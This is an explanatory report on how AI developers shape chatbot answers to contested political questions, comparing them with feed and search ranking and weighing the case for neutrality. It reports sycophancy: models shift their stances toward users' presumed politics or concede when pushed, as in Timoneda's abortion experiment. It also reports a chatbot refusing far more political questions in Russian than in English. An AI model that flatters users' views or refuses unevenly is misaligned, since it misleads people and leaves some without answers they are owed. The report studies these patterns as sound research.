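# What AI developers owe the public when language models answer contested moral and political questions

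## How a language model comes to answer a contested question

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, using probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok let people use such a model through a chat window. People ask them about recipes, computer code, homework and sometimes politics. Many political questions have plain answers, such as when the polls close. A contested question, such as whether abortion should be legal, is one on which informed people still disagree because their values differ, the evidence is unsettled, or both.

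If a user types that question and nothing else, the model gives its default answer, meaning its answer when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for a particular viewpoint. The developer made some replies likely and others rare through a long series of decisions, but nobody there wrote this reply in advance. The dispute over what developers owe the public is largely about how they should make those decisions and who else should have a say.

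### How many people ask

About half of US adults use chatbots and 13% get news from them, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March survey of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to learn about politics, while 24% use them to check claims they have come across and 23% to learn about a current issue. Most (63%) were not comfortable with a chatbot helping them choose a candidate.

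In Britain, 13% of eligible voters sought political information from a chatbot around the 2024 general election, according to the national survey in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). The think tank Demos put the share of adults using AI for election information at 20% before the local and devolved elections of May 2026, Local Government Lawyer reported. The second figure includes AI search services, so comparing the two doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

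Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, sorted 4.3 million publicly released chats from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them, using a broad definition that includes help with a government form. Most users in these political chats wanted information, a draft or a summary, and only a small minority voiced an opinion. The chats come from people who agreed to release them or chose to share them, so they are not a representative sample of the population. But ChatGPT alone had roughly 700 million weekly users by July 2025, so even a small share of their conversations is a large number.

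### Where developers' choices enter

The developer first chooses the text for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents. On abortion, the collection will include court rulings, sermons, medical guidance and forum arguments, and their proportions affect the probability the model assigns to different sentences. Most of the political material in a model's training data probably comes from this stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined open datasets and found that pre-training collections held 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content as the datasets for later stages.

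A model that has only been pre-trained does not yet answer questions. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as the political scientist Timoneda (2026) explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Developers therefore train it next on examples, each pairing a prompt with a response they consider good. A few thousand examples, or even one thousand, are enough for the model to generalise to new prompts. An example that answers a question about the death penalty by surveying the arguments could therefore also shape the model's answers about abortion, even if no example mentions abortion.

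The next stage is preference training, which rewards the model for answers that raters judge better. In the common version, the model writes several answers to one prompt and human raters rank them. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer trains the first model to score well by those predictions. Increasingly, an AI model does the rating. Human raters work from guidelines that contain political judgements. OpenAI has given "avoid taking a position on controversial topics" as an example of its guidance. A rater who followed that line would rank a list of arguments about abortion above an answer that concluded that abortion should or should not be legal. Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, which teaches the model to shift its answers towards the views the user is known or guessed to hold. This shift is called accommodation, or sycophancy.

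*Value Drifts* (2025) tested how much each stage matters by training a small open model on example answers and then on two popular public sets of preference ratings. The example answers set the model's stance on abortion, and the ratings barely changed it. That result holds for those ratings, but a company that wrote its own guidelines to change how its model handles abortion might get a different one.

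Developers often base the examples and the ratings on a behaviour document, a written statement of how the model should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec and Anthropic's is called a constitution. To write one, a developer has to decide which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and whose views deserve a hearing. This report discusses what the companies have decided about politics alongside the case for not taking sides.

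Other choices come after training. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or the deploying business places before the conversation, and changing it requires no retraining. A hospital could use one to keep its assistant off the subject of abortion, and a campaign group could use one to have its assistant argue the group's case. Filters work outside the model. Some block a request before it reaches the model, and others alter an answer before it reaches the user. A curt refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model.

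Last, some chatbots keep a memory of the user across conversations. The developer decides whether a remark about attending church can affect an answer about abortion months later. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether this kind of memory changes ChatGPT's answers. It saved the political views of two invented users to ChatGPT's memory, then asked the same eight questions for each user in separate chats.

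Outsiders can see little of this. They can read the behaviour documents, and in 2023 OpenAI published part of its rater guidelines on political topics. Researchers can inspect the training data of some open models. For the leading commercial products, the training text, example answers and ratings are mostly secret, and users do not usually see the system prompt. Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, says in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that without this information, it is hard to know what biases shape the answers. Timoneda adds that an outsider who notices a pattern usually cannot tell which step produced it. A user who gets a balanced answer also cannot know whether someone else got a partisan one.

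### Whose opinions came out: a first measurement

Because researchers cannot inspect the inside of the models, they question them and study the replies. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options with the distribution of answers among Americans as a whole and within 60 demographic groups.

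Their score respects the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that picks "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that picks "not at all". For two sets of opinions $D_1$ and $D_2$ over a set of questions $Q$, the score is

$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting along the scale that turns one spread of answers into the other. Identical spreads score 1. With four options and a group united on the first, a model that always picks the second option scores 2/3, and a model that always picks the fourth scores 0.

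Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models was. For most models, the gap was about as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Further training did not narrow it. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pre-trained, matched very conservative Americans and liberal Americans almost equally well (0.772 and 0.774). The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.721, a drop about twice as large for the very conservative. The scores fell partly because the model put nearly all its probability on a single option, whereas real groups are divided. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

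These models are old, and the questions were American and multiple-choice, which is not how people talk to a chatbot. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of preference training, because it groups models trained on example answers with models trained on ratings. Santurkar and colleagues warned against treating the score as a target, since a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices. Even so, training meant to make a model more agreeable to people in general had moved it towards some people's views and away from others'.

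### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

What makes an answer good depends on whether people disagree about facts or values. "Do abortion bans reduce the number of abortions?" is a question of fact. Data could in principle settle it, though the evidence may be hard to gather and the answer may vary by country. "Does a fetus have a claim to life that outweighs a woman's claim to decide about her own body?" is a question of value, and two people who accept the same data can still disagree about it.

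"Should abortion be legal?" is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Someone who thinks abortion is wrong might still oppose a ban because they believe bans do not work, and would support one if shown that they do. Someone else would keep the same view regardless of the evidence. A model leaves out evidence the first person needs if it treats the whole question as opinion, and it presents a moral judgement as a factual finding if it treats the whole question as one for experts.

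People dispute some questions of fact even when the evidence is clear, and they largely agree on some questions of value. Whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election is a question of fact on which the evidence is clear, yet Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* listed it in January 2024 among the things chatbot makers would have to decide how to handle. Whether Nazism was evil is a question of value, but hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should present both sides. For an experiment, Timoneda decided in advance where a good answer to each question would fall on a scale from 0 to 10. The target was the middle for abortion and 10 for both human-caused climate change and the condemnation of Nazism. Somebody has to sort questions in this way before a model can treat them differently, and people can disagree about the sorting.

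### The possible responses

A model can refuse to answer a contested question. It can survey the views, for example by setting out the main arguments for and against legal abortion without ranking them. It can answer conditionally, such as "if you hold that a fetus has full moral standing from conception, then most abortions will look wrong to you, and the open question is what the law should do about it". Or it can give an opinion. Refusing and surveying are both forms of reticence, which means handling a contested question without giving an opinion, but a survey leaves the user far better informed than a refusal does.

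All of these occur in practice. Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter whom NPR followed in September 2026, recalled that ChatGPT had once answered a political question with "I can't help you with that." This time it declined to tell him how to vote but compared the candidates by criteria he chose, which is close to a conditional answer. Before that year's Los Angeles mayoral primary, Claude went further and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a City Council member (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

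Every response to a contested question involves some judgement. Refusing to answer treats the subject as unfit for discussion. Summarising the positions on abortion means deciding how many to include, which to put first, and whether to write "fetus" or "unborn child". Answering conditionally means choosing which values to start from. Santurkar and colleagues wrote that any response, refusal included, "encodes an opinion", which is too strong if it means that a refusal takes a side on abortion.

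Companies also make different choices about how their models answer. In Timoneda's experiment, scripted users revealed a political leaning in small talk, asked six models about abortion or another topic, and pressed twice for a direct answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position with most users and shifted it towards each user's own. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, never took one. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with others, and Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. All six models agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so they were capable of doing the same on abortion.

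The companies did not necessarily plan these patterns. Timoneda found no guidance in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's published account of political even-handedness on how to treat a user whose politics the model has guessed. Some of the behaviour is probably an unintended by-product of training. It is still a choice in a weaker sense, because the developer can test for it and then change it or leave it alone. Each type of response also has a drawback. People can quote an opinion as the company's own, an answer adapted to the user looks like manipulation once people compare answers, and a refusal is not much help.

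### Who should decide

In February 2023, after complaints about politically biased answers from ChatGPT, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* OpenAI said that building a model is more like training a dog than like ordinary programming. It said that raters should not favour any political group, and that any bias that emerged anyway was a bug. It promised to improve ChatGPT's default behaviour, let users customise it within limits set by society, and seek public input on both the defaults and the limits. OpenAI said it worried that making all these decisions alone would concentrate too much power in its hands. It also acknowledged the danger that customisation, taken to the extreme, would produce chatbots that amplify whatever their users already believe.

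Three of the four main views of what developers owe the public appear in that post. The first is that a company whose product hundreds of millions of people use should not take sides, and that its model should help opponents and supporters of legal abortion equally well. The second, which the post leaves out, is that a model should give the answer that evidence and argument best support, even when one side dislikes it. The third is that developers should let users choose the viewpoint they hear, so that a Catholic and a secular feminist could each have an assistant that reasons from their own commitments. Supporters of the fourth object that the other three leave the company in charge, and they want the public to help set the rules.

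## How a model's answer differs from a ranked feed or search page

Much of what critics now say about chatbots began as criticism of ranking algorithms, the software that orders other people's posts or pages by a score, as in a social media feed or a page of search results. A ranking algorithm affects which opinions on abortion people come across, but it does not generate an answer about whether abortion should be legal. Not all of the earlier criticism applies to chatbots.

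### How a feed turns reactions into an order

When someone opens the main feed on X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers a few thousand candidate posts and has to put them in order. For each post, a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. It makes about sixty such predictions per post, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X released in August 2026. The software then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

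$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_{a} w_a \,\Pr(a \mid u,p)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $p$ is the post, $a$ runs over the possible reactions and $w_a$ is the weight for each. Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour, but people at the company set the weights, and so decide which reactions should raise a post's score and which should lower it.

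Two sets of published weights show how much can depend on one number. *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* (Landian News) lists Twitter's 2023 weights, including 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the weights for a like and a repost were unchanged, but the weight for a reply had fallen to 5. Suppose one post explains what an immigration bill would do and another insults the bill's supporters. The example below uses invented probabilities and counts only likes, reposts and replies.

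| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.20 |
| Insult | 6% | 2% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.15 |

With the 2023 weight, the explainer scores 0.5 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.05 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.285 and ranks below the insult. With the 2026 weight, the explainer ranks first. The insult ranks higher when the reply weight is above 10, because the explainer scores 0.10 more on likes and reposts, while the insult's reply probability is one percentage point higher. The ranking doesn't require anyone at the company to have read either post or to hold any view on immigration.

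The weights reflect values, but they also correct for how common each reaction is. X gives a predicted report a weight of −234. After some people concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, X's developers added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply probabilities, not counts. The note also says that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so a predicted report would hardly affect the score without a large weight. Even so, a predicted one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would take 0.234 off a post's score, more than either post in the example earns under the 2026 weights.

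X has since raised the reply weight for posts by friends. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the posts that provoked them, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said the change cut "ragebait" tenfold. Bier also called it a 15x boost, but by JOPR's account the code adds 15 to the usual weight of 5, which is a fourfold increase.

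Facebook's similar formula, Meaningful Social Interactions, combined likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues that such formulas mostly serve the individual user's enjoyment and stimulation, and that this is a choice of values even when nobody describes it as one. Facebook's effort to promote conversation between friends ended up spreading more misinformation. The company also tried pushing down posts that users had rated "bad for the world", but dropped the change because people used Facebook less.

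Publishing the weights does not make a feed easy to understand. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter stored the 2023 weights separately from the released code because it changed them often. In the first published version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter also withheld the trained prediction models and the user data, so outsiders could not determine why a given person saw a given post. The 2026 release included far more of the working system, with small versions that outsiders can run on synthetic data.

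### Early analyses of bias in software

Scholars described the general problem before social media existed. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people or groups in favour of others. This definition excludes random errors and consistent patterns that treat people fairly.

One of Friedman and Nissenbaum's main examples was a ranking algorithm. American airlines supplied travel agents with reservation systems that ranked flights, favouring journeys made entirely with one airline. A foreign airline with no domestic American routes could rarely offer such a journey to a smaller city, so its flights appeared lower in the list. Each screen showed only a few options, and agents made 90% of bookings from the first screen, according to a figure Friedman and Nissenbaum cite.

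In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias. Preexisting bias comes from the attitudes of the designers or their society. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery, such as a small screen. Emergent bias comes from use by people or in settings the designers had not planned for. Friedman and Nissenbaum also observed that a person can argue with a biased clerk but has no such way to appeal against biased software.

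Lucas Introna and Nissenbaum applied this kind of analysis to search engines in *Shaping the Web* (2000). They argued that search engines tended to favour popular and wealthy sites and leave others out, whether by design or by accident. Competition would not necessarily correct this, because people cannot easily judge a search engine by pages they never find. They wanted companies to disclose their rules for including and ordering pages, but recognised that site owners would use those rules to raise their own pages in the rankings.

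### What experiments on search and feeds found

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson later tested whether the order of search results affects people's opinions. Their 2015 paper, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, reports five experiments in two countries. In some of them, Americans who knew little about Australian politics researched two candidates for prime minister on an imitation of Google. Everyone had access to the same real web pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, while others saw pages favouring the opponent there.

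In experiments, biased search rankings shifted the voting preferences of undecided people by 20% or more. This measure is relative, so a candidate who went from 50 supporters to 60 would have gained 20%. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) describes one experiment with more than 2,000 Americans in which only 8.6% recognised the bias. On average, those who did moved even further towards the favoured candidate than the others. These experiments show how a search engine could influence people with no prior opinion and no other source, but they are not evidence that Google does this.

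When Twitter introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old timeline as a control group. The old timeline showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared these users with a sample who had the ranked timeline. They counted how many people in each group saw posts by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. An amplification of 100% meant that ranking doubled a party's reach.

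In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties at the extremes generally gained less than moderate ones. Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked for Twitter, could not say what caused the pattern, and it disappeared when they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. The study probably understates the effect of ranking, because people on the old timeline still saw posts that others had shared from ranked ones. A formula designed to predict likes and replies, not to favour a party, can still give one party a larger audience.

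A feed can give one party a larger audience without changing anyone's mind. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but Guess and colleagues (2023) detected no change in their political attitudes. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced about 23,000 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by roughly a third. Those users saw less uncivil content, but their attitudes did not measurably change either. Neither result rules out slower effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) notes, in discussing the chronological-feed experiment, that ranking may also change what people choose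 to post.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching in the other direction changed none of the political attitudes, and neither switch affected which party people supported.

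The likely reason is that the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following. If so, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, would miss the influence it had already had. But the effect appeared in a group of about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

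*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people so that they saw either more or fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. After ten days, their feelings towards the other party had moved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and compared each user's feed of posts from accounts they followed with the feed chosen by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's stated values. 404 Media reported that replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions but seemed to have an outsized effect on what the algorithm showed them next. The study was observational, so it cannot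 establish that replies caused the mismatch, but it is consistent with Bier's account of the reply weight.

Together, these experiments show that a company can affect what people see, and sometimes what they think, without writing anything about politics. Chatbots can also change people's views, so influence alone does not distinguish them from feeds and search pages.

### The case that little has changed

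A sceptic could say that a chatbot is another ranking algorithm. Preference training steers a model toward answers people are predicted to approve of, much as X's feed ranks posts by the reactions they are predicted to get. As a side effect, the model starts agreeing with its users, which resembles how a feed that rewards replies promotes provocative posts.

The values can also stay hidden. A model that surveys the abortion debate without giving an opinion could describe one side through a patient's story and the other through an abstract principle. It could also include the religious arguments against abortion but omit the secular ones. Every sentence might be accurate, yet the survey would favour one side, and readers would notice only if they already knew the missing arguments. Introna and Nissenbaum saw the same problem in search results.

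A token concession can make bias harder to see. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of giving people a single answer about a political candidate, either in a box above search results or aloud through an imitation of Amazon's Alexa. Simple ways of masking bias in the answers cut people's awareness of it almost to zero, but still left large shifts in opinion. A model's summary of the abortion debate that includes one weak counterargument might hide bias in the same way, although the study did not test this.

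Friedman and Nissenbaum's three sources of bias all apply to language models. Raters who share a political outlook can pass it on to the model through their rankings, which is preexisting bias. A limit on answer length can leave room for only the two most familiar positions, which is technical bias. Emergent bias can appear when people use a model built for general tasks to decide how to vote for mayor.

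Search engines had begun answering questions directly before ChatGPT. Google began putting answer boxes above its results in 2014. The share of searches that ended without a click rose from about 44% in 2016 to 65% in 2020, according to figures that Robert Epstein and colleagues cite.

The sceptic is right that a developer cannot keep values out of a model by stopping it from stating opinions, but this doesn't mean the developer's responsibilities are only those of a company that runs a feed.

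### Who wrote the words

Nearly every post in a feed has an author outside the company that runs the feed. If a post about abortion contains a lie, readers can look up who wrote it and blame that person, while the company is responsible for putting it at the top. A sentence that ChatGPT writes about abortion has no outside author. Millions of people wrote the training text, but none of them wrote that sentence, and the user wrote only the question. Responsibility for the words therefore falls mainly on the developer and on any business that deploys the model with its own instructions.

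The clearest difference between a feed and a chatbot is that the chatbot writes what it shows the reader. This matters most for default answers, where neither the user nor the operator has told the model which side to argue. Someone who asks for a speech against abortion and then delivers it has chosen the side and adopted the words. A campaign group that instructs its assistant to argue the group's case shares responsibility for what the assistant writes. When a model searches the web and quotes a page, the quoted words are still the page author's, although the model chose them and wrote the summary around them.

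A developer is more like an organisation that trains staff to answer a telephone helpline than an author such as a newspaper columnist. A columnist knows what they wrote and can defend it, whereas nobody at OpenAI has read most of ChatGPT's answers. The helpline organisation does not script every call, but it is responsible for the training, for the pattern of advice callers get, and for correcting faults once it learns of them.

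On this view, a developer cannot say that it merely passes on what other people think. A slant that persists across many answers is much stronger grounds for complaint than one strange sentence, which does not prove that the company holds the opinion in it. The complaint is stronger still if the developer knew about the slant. Whether the law treats rankings or model answers as the company's own speech is a separate question.

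### Whether a model speaks in one voice

In a feed, a bishop and the director of an abortion clinic can each make their own case, whereas a chatbot describes both positions itself. Even so, feeds often don't expose people to more disagreement. For the Democrats whom Gauthier and colleagues studied, only 9.3% of the political posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative. An answer that sets out both sides of the abortion debate could contain far more of the opposing case.

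In a feed, readers can see who is speaking. They know that a bishop and a clinic director have commitments, and can discount what each says. When a model paraphrases them, readers lose that clue and may not notice that one argument has become milder or vaguer than its supporters would make it. A developer's model should therefore describe each position in terms that the people who hold it would accept, a responsibility that a platform showing the original posts does not have. Quoting those people or linking to their statements would help.

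A model presents a single voice only within a conversation. Different users can get different answers, as Timoneda's experiment on abortion showed, so a model does not necessarily have one editorial line. Retraining a model can alter its answers to hundreds of millions of people, but this reach is not unique to chatbots, since changing the weight that a ranking algorithm gives to replies can also reorder a very large number of feeds.

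### Whether silence is visible

People scroll through a feed without asking it a question. If it showed someone nothing about abortion for a month, they might not notice. Bernstein and colleagues note that Meta has said amplifying political content is not a goal of its Threads platform. A Threads user does not experience this policy as a refusal.

Even the author of a post may not realise that the software has restricted it. Antipov explains that some of X's filters let followers see a post but keep it out of recommendations to strangers, so the usual readers keep reacting but new ones stop arriving. X has begun testing a tool that shows some users whether such restrictions have applied to them.

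Someone who asks a chatbot whether abortion should be legal can see whether it answers. Search engines fall between feeds and chatbots. People ask search engines questions, but normally get a list of pages, so outright refusals are rare.

Only the person who receives a refusal sees it. Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English, according to research by Urman and Makhortykh that Timoneda cites. A Russian speaker could not tell from a refusal that English speakers usually got an answer. An argument missing from an otherwise full answer is even harder to notice. Because the user asked a direct question, the developer owes them at least a reason for a refusal. The developer should also be able to explain why the model refuses one group of users more often than another. Outsiders will have to test the model systematically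 to find such patterns.

### Whether the rules can be written in plain language

Most people cannot tell from a reply weight of 13.5 how a feed will treat the immigration debate. OpenAI's instruction to raters not to favour any political group is much easier to discuss, because people with no technical training can ask what counts as a political group, or whether treating every group alike is the right aim when one of them is wrong about the facts.

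The contrast is smaller than it looks, because feeds and search also involve written rules. Social media companies publish rules on what people may post, and Google publishes guidelines for the people who rate its search results. Engineers can now also build written rules into a feed. Bernstein and colleagues describe prompting a language model to rate a post's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3, using a definition from social science. A ranking algorithm can then use that rating to move the post up or down. In experiments with American partisans, feeds that used such ratings reduced hostility between the parties compared with feeds ranked by engagement.

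Written rules also control a model less directly than weights control a feed. If X changes the reply weight to 5, the software multiplies by exactly 5, although the political effect is hard to foresee. If a developer writes that its model should treat political groups fairly, people can understand the aim, but the model may not follow the rule reliably even after training, and people may not know how often it does.

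Written rules make developers easier to hold to account. X's weights don't commit the company to putting either the explainer or the insult first, so a user who dislikes the order cannot accuse X of breaking its word. A developer that says its model will not favour a political group has made a public commitment. This is not evidence that the developer has kept the commitment, but researchers can check the model's answers against it.

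### Whether the answer has a rival beside it

Privacy is a poor way to distinguish chatbots from feeds. A personalised feed is also private in practice, since nobody else sees quite the same one. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* describes influence through search results and other online content as brief, hard to trace and difficult for opponents to counter, and people now make the same complaints about chatbots. But a chatbot conversation usually leaves a transcript that the user can save or show to someone else, whereas a feed may change the next time it loads.

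The more important difference is that a chatbot normally gives one answer, with nothing from a competing source unless the model includes it. A search page lists other pages below the top result, and a post on X has replies underneath, though many people never look at them.

In 2022 experiments by Robert Epstein and colleagues on 1,736 Americans, biased answer boxes shifted voting preferences by as much as 38.6%, and people who saw a box could spend less time searching and click on fewer results. One biased spoken answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. As in the search experiments, participants barely knew the candidates, and some answers were as blunt as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", so the percentages do not predict how much a careful chatbot would sway an informed voter. The drop in clicks is more telling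 because it suggests that some people stop looking once they have an answer.

A chatbot user can argue back, which Friedman and Nissenbaum thought biased software did not allow. The user can ask for the strongest opposing case or demand a source. But the reply comes from the same model, which may concede simply because the user objected, so its concession is poor evidence that the user was right. Someone who wants an independent check still has to look outside the conversation.

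If a model's answer to a contested question leaves out the opposing case, many users will not come across it in that conversation. A newspaper can print a one-sided column on abortion beside an opposing one, and a platform can rely on other posts to present the other side, but a model's developer cannot count on either. The developer therefore has a stronger reason than a feed or search company to make sure the answer includes the main opposing arguments or links to people who make them. The answer can still include a judgment about which side is more convincing.

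## The view that models should not take sides

Supporters of this view think a model's default answer to a contested question should explain the disagreement fairly and leave the conclusion to the user. A developer that trained its model to favour or oppose legal abortion could put that opinion in front of millions of people, usually with no opposing answer beside it. Supporters think no company should do this. They still want the model to discuss politics and to present settled facts as settled. If someone asks whether abortion causes breast cancer, for example, the model can say that large studies have found no link.

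### The reasons for reticence

The most common argument against taking sides is that these models reach so many people. If a company makes a mistake in training a model that hundreds of millions of people use, the mistake can appear in every conversation on the subject. Even without mistakes, a model that took sides would give a small group of employees more influence over public opinion than people in a democracy usually accept from anyone they can't vote out.

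OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) raises a similar worry. If OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obeying instructions, but the same reasoning applies to giving opinions. Newspaper owners are also unelected, but people often choose a newspaper for its outlook. Someone who started using ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets did not choose it for its views on abortion.

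Another argument is that people should form their own political judgements. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that a model fails to respect the user's independence if it argues more persuasively for one side or refuses to engage with some arguments. Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) bases the case for neutrality on the equal dignity of the people who disagree, not on their opinions being equally good. A supporter of legal abortion can think that its opponents are badly wrong and still accept that they deserve a fair hearing.

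Finally, a source that people on all sides trust is useful to everyone, much as official statistics are. Two people who disagree about abortion can at least argue from the same figures if both trust the source. OpenAI says in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that people can use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas only if they trust it to be objective. If conservatives came to see ChatGPT as a liberal product, they might also stop trusting its answers about vaccines or interest rates.

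Companies also have a commercial reason to want this trust. Stray notes that newspapers adopted objectivity in the early twentieth century partly because appealing to all sides was good business. A company afraid of losing customers may avoid giving offence even where fairness doesn't require it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The case against models volunteering opinions is stronger than the case against giving them when a user asks. The model's reach and the lack of a democratic mandate still count against answering, because millions of people might ask. Concern for users' independence doesn't clearly count against it, because an adult who asks a friend for an opinion hasn't stopped thinking, and a friend who refused for the adult's own good would seem patronising. The effect on trust depends on how people react.

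### Doctors, teachers and civil servants

Supporters of reticence often compare models with people who keep their politics out of their work. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be reticent by default about its own opinions on hot-button issues, as most professionals who deal with the public are. In February 2025, OpenAI compared its models to a "high-integrity human assistant" who helps people make their own decisions.

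Professionals keep their political views to themselves for different reasons. A patient may be frightened and can't easily walk out, so a doctor who remarked on how to vote would be taking advantage of their position. Teachers' pupils are young and have to attend. In England and Wales, the Education Act 1996 requires schools to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in lessons and to take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced account of opposing views. British civil servants have to serve ministers of any party equally well, and ministers would be unlikely to trust officials who had campaigned against them.

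A chatbot has something in common with doctors, teachers and civil servants. People bring it medical worries, pupils use it for homework, and its developer wants members of every party to rely on it. But an adult who types "should abortion be legal?" is not a captive audience like a pupil in class. Civil servants keep their views to themselves so that elected ministers can decide, whereas no elected person steps in when a chatbot declines to give an opinion. Chatbot users also have no equivalent of the medical regulator to which patients can complain about a doctor who abuses the role.

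Professional reticence also covers only part of a person's life. A doctor who says nothing about abortion law at work can join a march at the weekend, and the patient can talk politics with someone else. A general-purpose chatbot has no off-duty role, and someone who relied on one for most of their reading and conversation would meet the same reticence in most of what they read and discussed. Doctors do give opinions on medicine, such as advising against treatments that don't work, so the comparison supports withholding a view on the morality of abortion but not on its medical risks.

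Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023) argue in *Appropriateness is all you need!* that what is appropriate to say in human conversation depends on the speakers' relationship, what they already know about each other and who else is present. A general-purpose chatbot has little of this context. They conclude that developers should limit the topics chatbots discuss, but warn that making a chatbot wholly inoffensive could leave it useless. For politics, it makes more sense for developers to vary a chatbot's reticence with the task than to ban the topic. A student preparing for a debate needs a chatbot that will argue hard against legal abortion, while a voter comparing candidates mainly needs information without advocacy.

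### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI has the most detailed public rules. Under its October 2025 Model Spec, a model should answer factual questions from the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The model should make an exception for grave violations of human rights. If asked whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified, it should clearly say that they are wrong. It should also answer plainly when a question only sounds controversial. In one example, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war, and the right answer is "Yes".

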